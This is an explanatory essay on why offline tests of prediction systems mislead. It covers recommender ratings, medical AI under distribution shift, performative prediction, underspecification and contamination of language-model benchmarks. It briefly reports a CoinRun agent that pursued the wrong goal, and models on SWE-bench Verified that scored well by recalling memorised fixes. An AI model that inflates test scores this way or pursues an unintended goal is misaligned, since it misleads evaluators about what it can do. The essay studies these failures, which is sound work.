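Nickel illustrated the theorem with MovieLens 100k, a dataset of 100,000 film ratings. He computed 100 complete tables of rank 50 that all reproduce the recorded ratings almost exactly, then compared their values in the cells without a recorded rating. In half of those cells, the highest and lowest values were more than 77 percent of the rating scale apart, or about three stars. The median difference between any two tables was 23 to 49 percent of the scale, or roughly one to two stars. A model that matched one table perfectly would be badly wrong if another were true, and no test on the recorded ratings could reveal the error.

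The condition also affects some groups more than others. If tastes have rank 60, up to 67 percent of the users who listed their occupation as technician have enough connected ratings for a valid test, but only 14 percent of homemakers do. A single average score for the whole site would not show this difference.

Nickel's procedure favored new tables that differed from the earlier ones, so the 100 tables were not typical of those that fit the ratings. The experiment shows how much tables that fit the ratings can differ, but not how much two randomly chosen ones would differ, or how plausible any of them is as a description of people's tastes.

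### How much depends on the assumptions

Nickel's argument relies heavily on the assumption that ratings can take any value. Star ratings lie between 1 and 5, which limits how large an error can be. Suppose Netflix drew 10,000 pairs of users and films at random and obtained a rating for each. Hoeffding's inequality would then give a margin for the average error over all pairs, even though nearly all users would have no rating in the sample. Sparse records can therefore be enough for testing when ratings are bounded and the pairs are drawn at random. The problem arises when records are sparse and users and recommenders have selected them. Nickel outlines an extension to bounded ratings but doesn't prove it in full.

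The uniform target is also open to question. A typical Netflix member looks at 10 to 20 titles before losing interest, so errors on titles far down the ranking may never affect anyone. But to find the best 20 titles, a service has to judge the others well enough to leave them out, and it is a loss if a member never sees a film they would have loved. The sensible target lies somewhere between the recorded pairs and all possible pairs, and nobody knows exactly where.

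The most debatable step is treating all possible worlds as equally likely. A table in which a fan of nine Westerns hates the tenth counts as much as one in which the fan likes it. Most people would consider the second more probable, and models that do well in practice use such regularities. The MovieLens study by Parajuli and colleagues suggests that this is justified, since ordinary tests predicted users' judgements better than chance. There would be no reason to expect even that result if the real world were a random pick from Nickel's possible worlds.

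Nickel answers that a test based on such beliefs is only as good as the beliefs, which the same records can't confirm. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula M ∧ A → I, the assumptions A cover little more than the sampling itself if the data are a random sample from the target distribution, but with selected records they have to include a theory of people's tastes. Read this way, the theorem shows that offline scores can't by themselves justify claims about all users and items, not that they are worthless.

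Nickel accepts that tests remain valid for the distribution the records came from, and that valid inferences are possible for well-connected parts of the graph. An engineer can therefore use held-back ratings to estimate how well a model predicts further ratings of the same kind. Based on the k-core condition, Nickel also suggests collecting new ratings where they would bring the most users and items into the core.

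Nickel extends the argument to question answering by treating facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Socrates, has property, mortal). The table has three dimensions, and each cell records whether a statement is true. Published text covers some subjects far more than others, so the records are again dense in a few regions and sparse across most of the table. He concludes that neither gathering more text nor building benchmarks of limited size can show how well a system answers questions across the whole domain.

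This extension is weaker than the result for recommenders. Nickel reduces the three-dimensional table to a flat one by summing over the predicates, and leaves the general case for later work. Truth values are bounded, so the argument also depends on the part he only outlines. And a uniform target over all triples would consist mostly of statements nobody would ask about. The underlying concern still holds, however, because a system may score well on questions about famous people and places, where there is plenty of text for training and testing, and that score is little evidence of how well it would do on obscure ones.

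### Why recommenders can manage without a valid offline test

Recommendation fails two of the five conditions for a useful test. Recorded cases come from a different source than the cases a new system will handle, and the system's outputs change what users do, which changes later records. The records are not an i.i.d. sample of future use, and splitting them by date or reweighting them corrects only part of the problem. Only substitutes for success, such as clicks and subscriptions, can be measured exactly.

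Companies can cope with the faults in their records because the other conditions hold well. The task changes little from day to day, millions of users supply new cases at almost no cost, and a bad suggestion wastes about a minute of a user's time. If one version in an A/B test performs badly, the company withdraws it before most users see it. A hospital or a bank may have records with the same faults, but it can't test a model by giving a few thousand people inaccurate risk scores for six months.

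## Prediction systems that passed their tests and met different cases in use

From about 2016, neural networks that had done well on photographs began to do well on medical images. Because hospitals can't freely experiment on patients, developers and regulators relied mostly on scores from patient records held back from training. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), approval rules in the United States and Europe focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require evidence that patients fared better. Several of these systems then performed differently in clinics than in testing.

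### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Researchers usually score such systems by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, with no patient in both the training and test sets. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

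The 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals the network was trained on. The network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH's. About nine in ten of the X-rays labeled pneumonia in the mixed test set therefore came from Mount Sinai, but only about a fifth of those without that label did. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gets an AUC of 0.861.

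Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To check whether the pneumonia network used this, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5 percent of the patients had pneumonia, and only how those cases were split between the hospitals varied.

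| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to score on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Pooling X-rays from different hospitals may well have improved the network, though it inflated the test score far more. The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for a network trained on the NIH's X-rays alone and 0.756 for one trained on Mount Sinai's alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that developers should avoid pooling.

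Building a separate model for each hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1 percent of the ward patients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8 percent in the emergency department. A network could tell the two departments' images apart without error. The researchers noticed the scanner difference only when they checked the images by hand.

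### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

As before, let Q be the distribution of the test cases and P the distribution of the cases in use. Either one can be written as a product in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y | x) = P(y)·P(x | y).

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the answer does not, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, and the NIH's were 47. Suppose a model is wrong for 10 percent of patients under 60 and 20 percent of older ones. If 80 percent of the test patients are under 60, its error rate is 12 percent. In a hospital where only 30 percent are under 60, its error rate is 17 percent. A developer who knows both age distributions can predict this increase by giving each test case the weight P(x)/Q(x). This method works like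 inverse-propensity weighting of film ratings and has the same limits.

In label shift, the answers become more or less common, but cases with a given answer look the same: P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x | y) = Q(x | y). The spam filter that met more spam was an example. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in use / odds of disease in the test data).

The odds of pneumonia were 0.342/0.658 ≈ 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.010/0.990 ≈ 0.010 in Indiana. If a well-calibrated Mount Sinai model gives an X-ray a 50 percent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1, the same X-ray in Indiana has odds of 0.010/0.52 ≈ 0.019, or about a 1.9 percent chance. In Zech and colleagues' study, with the threshold set to catch at least 95 percent of cases, the network trained at Mount Sinai was right in 48 percent of its positive calls there and 1.1 percent in Indiana. Nearly all of that fall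 occurred because the disease was rarer in Indiana.

In concept shift, the relation between x and y changes, so P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, and the labels at the NIH and in Indiana were stricter. The same X-ray could therefore be labelled positive at Mount Sinai and negative at the other two. The old labels contain no information about the new relation, so neither correction works and developers have to collect new labels.

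In practice, these shifts usually occur together. The X-rays differ in all three ways, and Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed. Testing a model on data from a later period can reduce its performance as much as testing it on data from another hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a model for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the pandemic's first year, but 0.67 on another set from the same institution that ran eleven months longer.

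### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy failed in a different way. The disease can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early, and Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's network was more than 90 percent accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

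Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses who used the system in eleven Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). The fieldwork took eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Google had designed the system to reject photographs below a certain quality. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

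Accuracy measured only on good photographs leaves out the patients whose photographs the system rejects. A system that accepts 79 percent of photographs and judges 95 percent of those correctly gives 75 percent of patients a correct result on the spot.

The network remained accurate on the pictures it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients at nine sites in the same national programme. The system caught 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the regional specialists who checked the same images. Both cleared about 95 percent of the patients without such disease. Google had meanwhile changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected pictures alongside the medical records before any patient had to travel.

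The system later screened more than 600,000 people in India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 4,537 photographs from this screening and had three eye doctors grade each one. Among the pictures it accepted, the system recognised 97.0 percent of the severe cases as severe. It rated the other four cases as moderate, which still led to a referral. This result slightly overstates the system's accuracy, because the researchers dropped pictures on which the doctors could not agree. The system also still rejected many pictures: 20.9 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for the doctors. It rejected about a third of the pictures from patients over 60.

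Google announced in *Supporting a healthier and greener India with our AI* that it has since licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand for about 6 million more screenings. Its record is weak evidence of how well rival products work. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared several systems in India and found that they caught 60 to 98 percent of patients with the disease, depending on the system.

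### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early antibiotics can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scored every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67 percent), although it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Doctors had often already acted, so the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis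 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Part of the gap was concept shift. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and that its analysis wasn't wrong. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input raises the test score without giving the doctor any new information. This resembles leakage, except that the information is available in use but comes too late to help. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from later checks elsewhere that range from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

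Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it learns from a standard clinical definition instead, and each hospital trains it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 visits at four health systems, starting when each switched to the new version. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients.

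The new version still needs local checks and adjustment. To catch 60 percent of cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next twelve hours. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, since Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

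### When a forecast changes the outcome

An alert is hard to score because it is meant to change what doctors do. The definition of sepsis in the 2026 study requires a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. A useful alert can also count as false, because a patient whose organ failure is prevented by prompt treatment never meets the definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be too high because alerts can lead doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics, but they point out that sepsis rates did not change at any site after the switch and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version.

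Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary supervised learning, the distribution P stays fixed while the developer looks for a good model. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model's parameters θ, so the quantity to minimise is

R(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y)], where (X, Y) follows P_θ.

Suppose a ward takes more precautions when its forecast sepsis rate θ is higher, so that the actual rate is 0.30 − 0.5θ. A model trained on records from before any forecasts predicts 30 percent. The staff respond, and the rate falls to 15 percent. A model retrained on the new records forecasts 15 percent, the staff relax, and the rate rises to 22.5 percent. With further retraining, the forecast and the actual rate both settle at 20 percent, where the forecast produces the rate it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call such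 a point performatively stable, and they prove that repeated retraining reaches one if the loss is well behaved and the distribution responds weakly enough. If the staff reacted more than twice as strongly, the forecasts would swing more widely with each retraining.

A stable forecast is accurate, but it isn't necessarily the best one for patients. The original forecast of 30 percent was twice the actual rate, but it kept that rate at 15 percent.

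A held-back test set can't show any of these effects, because its data come from before the model was in use. Netflix can measure them with A/B tests, but a hospital needs a clinical trial.

### Underspecification: models that tie on the test

Even without feedback, two models f and g can have almost the same risk under Q and very different risks under P, so a test score may not show which is better. The usual procedure then picks between them more or less by chance. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

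Their introductory example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of people infected at time t is roughly

I(t) = I₀·exp((β − 1/D)·t).

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. Cases grow at a rate of 0.20 per day both with β = 0.30 and D = 10 and with β = 0.45 and D = 4, so the two versions fit the first weeks equally well, including any days a developer holds back for testing. But 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, compared with 12 percent in the second.

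Neural networks have millions of parameters, so many different networks can score equally well on the same test. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the same networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Fifty copies of an image classifier had nearly identical accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary test, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied many times more. Copies of a network for diabetic retinopathy performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer who trains one copy and tests it only on familiar images can't tell how well it will perform on unfamiliar ones.

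In the video game CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports that the agent collected the coin about 95 percent of the time by the end of training. When the coin was moved, the agent ignored it and ran on to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies.

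The agent had learned to play well but with a different aim, and testing it on any number of ordinary held-out levels would not have revealed this. Plaut and his colleagues later let such an agent ask a mentor for help when it met something unfamiliar. Two established methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random, perhaps because only one small yellow object had moved.

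### Test sets made different on purpose

The developers could have tested the model with the coin moved before release. The usual random split makes test cases as similar to the training cases as possible, so it can show whether a model has overfitted its sample but not whether it has overfitted the distribution that the sample came from. Test cases for the second kind of overfitting should be far from the training data but still belong to the task.

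A demanding test of a network meant to find pneumonia on chest X-rays anywhere would use X-rays from a country, a make of scanner and a group of patients that were all missing from training. Doing well on that test would be much better evidence that the network has learned to recognise pneumonia than doing well on a random split of the data. Failure on X-rays of broken wrists would not count against the network, because wrists were never part of its task.

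In 2018, Lake and Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When they split the commands randomly into training and test sets, the networks got almost every test command right. But the best network got only about 1 percent right when "jump" appeared in training only by itself and the test commands combined it with other words.

In leave-one-domain-out testing, a developer with data from several hospitals, cameras or countries trains a model on data from all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten data sets with prepared splits of this kind. One consists of pictures of lymph-node tissue, some with tumours, from five hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation set and the fifth the test set. A standard network correctly classified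 about 93 percent of new pictures from the training hospitals and about 70 percent of those from the fifth. Another data set tests whether a classifier of wild animals still works on photographs from cameras in new places.

Such tests also have drawbacks. A low score may mean only that the new cases are harder, as Recht and colleagues suspected of their rebuilt ImageNet test. The effective sample can also be small. Thousands of pictures from one extra hospital measure accuracy at that hospital precisely, but they count as a single observation about hospitals in general. Even with five hospitals drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of about 60 percentage points.

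Developers also have to choose settings without looking at the domain they left out. If they tune on it, the model may overfit the new distribution instead of the old one. For the same reason, a test set from a distant domain quickly becomes unreliable with reuse, so a careful developer would keep several in reserve. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed to carry over to new domains, tuning all of them under the same rules, and found that ordinary training did about as well.

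Someone also has to decide which cases belong to the task, because the developer can't get this boundary from the data. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) notes that tasks have no single true definition and form a hierarchy, from narrow ones such as telling dogs and cats apart to broad ones such as classifying images in general. If a hospital will use a network only on its own patients, X-rays from another continent are outside the task, and a poor score on them is no reason to reject the network.

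### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

Developers may not need distant test sets to choose between models if the best model on familiar data is also the best on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues presented strong evidence that it is in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained many image models and tested them on familiar data and on shifted versions of it, including the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests and the WILDS collections of satellite images and wild animals. When they plotted each model's two scores against each other, on a scale stretched near 0 and 100 percent, the points fell close to a straight line. Models were usually less accurate on the shifted pictures, but those that did better on familiar pictures almost always did better on the shifted ones too.

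The same paper reports exceptions. On the tissue pictures from five hospitals, accuracy at the training hospitals was a poor predictor of accuracy at the fifth, and the pattern also failed to hold for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10. In 2022, Teney and colleagues reported cases in real data where the two scores move in opposite directions. They argued that earlier studies had missed such cases by looking at too narrow a range of models. Sanyal and colleagues showed in 2024 that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relation.

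The engineered pneumonia experiment shows how a reversal happens. As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the AUC rose on test data from the hospitals used in training and fell on data from Indiana. The five networks had different training and test sets, so they aren't a direct counterexample to Miller and colleagues. But the mechanism is general, because a shortcut that works only on data like the training data raises the score there and lowers it elsewhere.

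Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many collections of shifted data are poor tests of robustness because models that score higher on the original data also score higher on the shifted data. A model that depends on a shortcut does not lose accuracy if the shortcut still works after the shift. On this view, the straight lines partly reflect which shifts researchers happened to collect. Developers can use a test on familiar data to choose a model when they have reason to think that no such shortcut exists. They seldom have such a reason in medicine, where disease rates differ between scanners, wards and hospitals.

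### A trial with 106,000 women

The most direct solution is to test the system in use. Swedish researchers did this for breast screening in a randomised trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

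Nobody knows at the time of screening which cancers the readers have missed. The researchers therefore waited for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, is then

detected cancers / (detected cancers + interval cancers).

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
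| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) summarises. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant. The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, but this difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 percent more, so the system narrowly passed. Radiologists in the AI group had 44.2 percent less reading to do.

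Unlike an AUC on old mammograms, these figures reflect the whole process from image to diagnosis, including any effect of radiologists trusting the system too much or ignoring its marks. Random assignment also ruled out a shift between hospitals or years as an explanation for the difference.

The trial had to be large because only about eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or in the following two years. Even an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women did not establish whether the AI group had a higher detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the rates as 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, with a p-value of 0.052. The main result was published nearly five years after the first woman was screened.

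The trial tested only one way of using AI in one country. In Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, a study found 13.8 percent more cancers with AI support. Another trial replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found about as many cancers as before. The 2026 review of mammography averages the three results but advises readers not to use the average, because the trials addressed different questions. A hospital with a different procedure would have to decide which trial's procedure resembles its own. A developer who updates a system every few months would have replaced the tested version many times before the last interval cancers were counted.

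## Language models: unknown training data and no fixed task

A large language model has no single job, and its users don't know what data it was trained on, whereas a mammography system has one job and its developers know which images they trained it on. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and companies can train on most of what they can collect from the web. After this stage, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Users set the model a task by describing it in a prompt.

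Unknown training data and the lack of a fixed task undermine both assumptions behind Hoeffding's bound. A public test may be in the training text, and outsiders usually can't check. A language model also has no single target distribution. A lawyer, a schoolchild and a programmer use the same model for different things, and the mix of uses changes from month to month. An evaluator can measure accuracy on one kind of question very precisely and still know little about how well the model serves any of these users.

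### How test questions get into the training text

Contamination is leakage in which test items, or close copies of them, appear in a language model's training text. This happens most simply when a test set is published. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report that every major language model they tried had learned the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. Test items can also enter through fine-tuning data, because developers often build new collections out of old ones. For example, the prompts in Nectar, a widely used collection, come from at least six others. Even running a test can expose the questions, since an evaluator has to send them to the company that hosts the model.

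A developer watching the training run would see nothing wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the training loss falls and the test score rises, as they would if the model had improved.

Developers who have the training text can search it for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including the coding test Terminal-Bench. The check combined searches for identical passages and near-duplicates with a comparison of meaning. Each method catches cases that the one before it misses. For example, if a test question is about a baker who sells 48 rolls, a version about a florist who sells 48 roses may share no long passage with it, and a French translation shares hardly any words.

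Outsiders have to infer what was in the training data from the model's behaviour. They can ask it to complete a test question from memory, or use membership inference, which estimates from the model's predictions whether it has seen a text before. They can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model's score falls.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, commissioned about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They matched the two sets on measures such as the number of steps and the share of people who could solve the problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models lost little. The models that assigned the highest probability to the wording of the old problems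 tended to lose the most, which suggests partial memorisation. Unlike the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test, this drop spared some models, so the old problems had distorted comparisons between models as well as their scores.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each problem comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a user's report of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. In August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon reported scores on it with almost every major model release.

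Eighteen months later OpenAI abandoned it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and gave each to at least six engineers, who found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required some detail of the original repair. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

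A model that solved every other problem and failed those 82 would score 83.6 percent, not far above the record at the time. Because the tests are faulty, a model can score higher than that mainly by guessing or remembering the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that the required parameter was added in version 4.1 of Django, a toolkit for building websites.

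OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone. This is good evidence that each model's training data included some of the problems. It doesn't show how many points this added to any model's score, and the examples OpenAI published are among the worst it found.

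OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model could reproduce a whole fix from memory. The newer test also draws on public code, so it may be at an earlier stage of the same decline. Even without contamination, passing the test doesn't establish that anyone would want to use the code.

### Practising for the kind of question

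Contamination explains only some high test scores. A model can also score well because its developers trained it on the same kind of question, even if it never saw the test. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), which audits about six million training examples for overlap with its tests, distinguishes task relatedness from contamination because related tasks do not prove that test items leaked.

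Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practice contributes. They took 56 models that had been through pretraining only and scored them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. Then they fitted the formula

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report mixing test-like material into pretraining, and 0 for older models. θ, the number of interest, is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

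Next they fine-tuned every model on the same data and measured θ again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. As a check, they fine-tuned some of the older models on this data beforehand, to see whether that would produce a similar lead and whether giving every model the same training would then remove it.

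| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | MMLU after equal training | GSM8K | GSM8K after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared. A second experiment suggests that the newer models hadn't simply memorised the test. On two other sets of questions, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation, without showing it the list of possible answers. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the same answers as options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Memory of the questions would probably have helped in both formats.

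A few training examples of a task may be enough to improve a model's performance on it. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the fine-tuning data of Vicuna and Alpaca, two models built on Meta's LLaMA, for examples of RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples and Alpaca's contained none. Vicuna did 10.6 percent better than LLaMA on the task and Alpaca did 3.1 percent better, though their data also differed in other ways.

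Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practice as cheating. It makes models more useful, and nobody could forbid it. But a higher score can then come from a better model or from a better-prepared one, and a buyer can't tell which from the score alone.

### Training every model before the test

Hardt's group addresses this by preparing all the models equally. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's training examples, used a validation set to choose the best of three settings, and then scored the model on the test set. This restores a known, shared training stage without repeating the pretraining.

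Average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings then rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 88 percent of the time instead of 76. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. In this restricted sense, language models have stable rankings, like those of the ImageNet years.

The method measures what a model could do after fine-tuning, which suits a firm that plans to fine-tune one on its own documents. Someone who will only type prompts needs to know how the model does without fine-tuning. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and outsiders can't fine-tune many commercial models on equal terms. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had behaved oddly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. That may have been sensible, but it probably increased the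 agreement between benchmarks. The method also needs at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, which many newer tests don't have. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version that adapts each model by reinforcement learning without a separate training set, and reports a similar gain in agreement between two mathematics tests.

### Why a combined ranking is unstable

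Because a language model has no single task, evaluators usually give it many tests and combine the results. Some average the scores. Others use the win rate, as HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford University, has done. The win rate is how often a model scores higher than another model on a test, averaged over all the other models and all the tests.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Suppose models A and B take five tests. A is better on three and B on two, so A leads by 60 percent to 40. Now someone adds a weak model, C, and the tests rank the three like this:

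| Tests | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

Each model now has ten comparisons. A wins three against B and three against C, or 60 percent. B wins two against A and all five against C, or 70 percent. C wins two, or 20 percent. B has overtaken A, although neither model has changed and every test still puts them in the same order.

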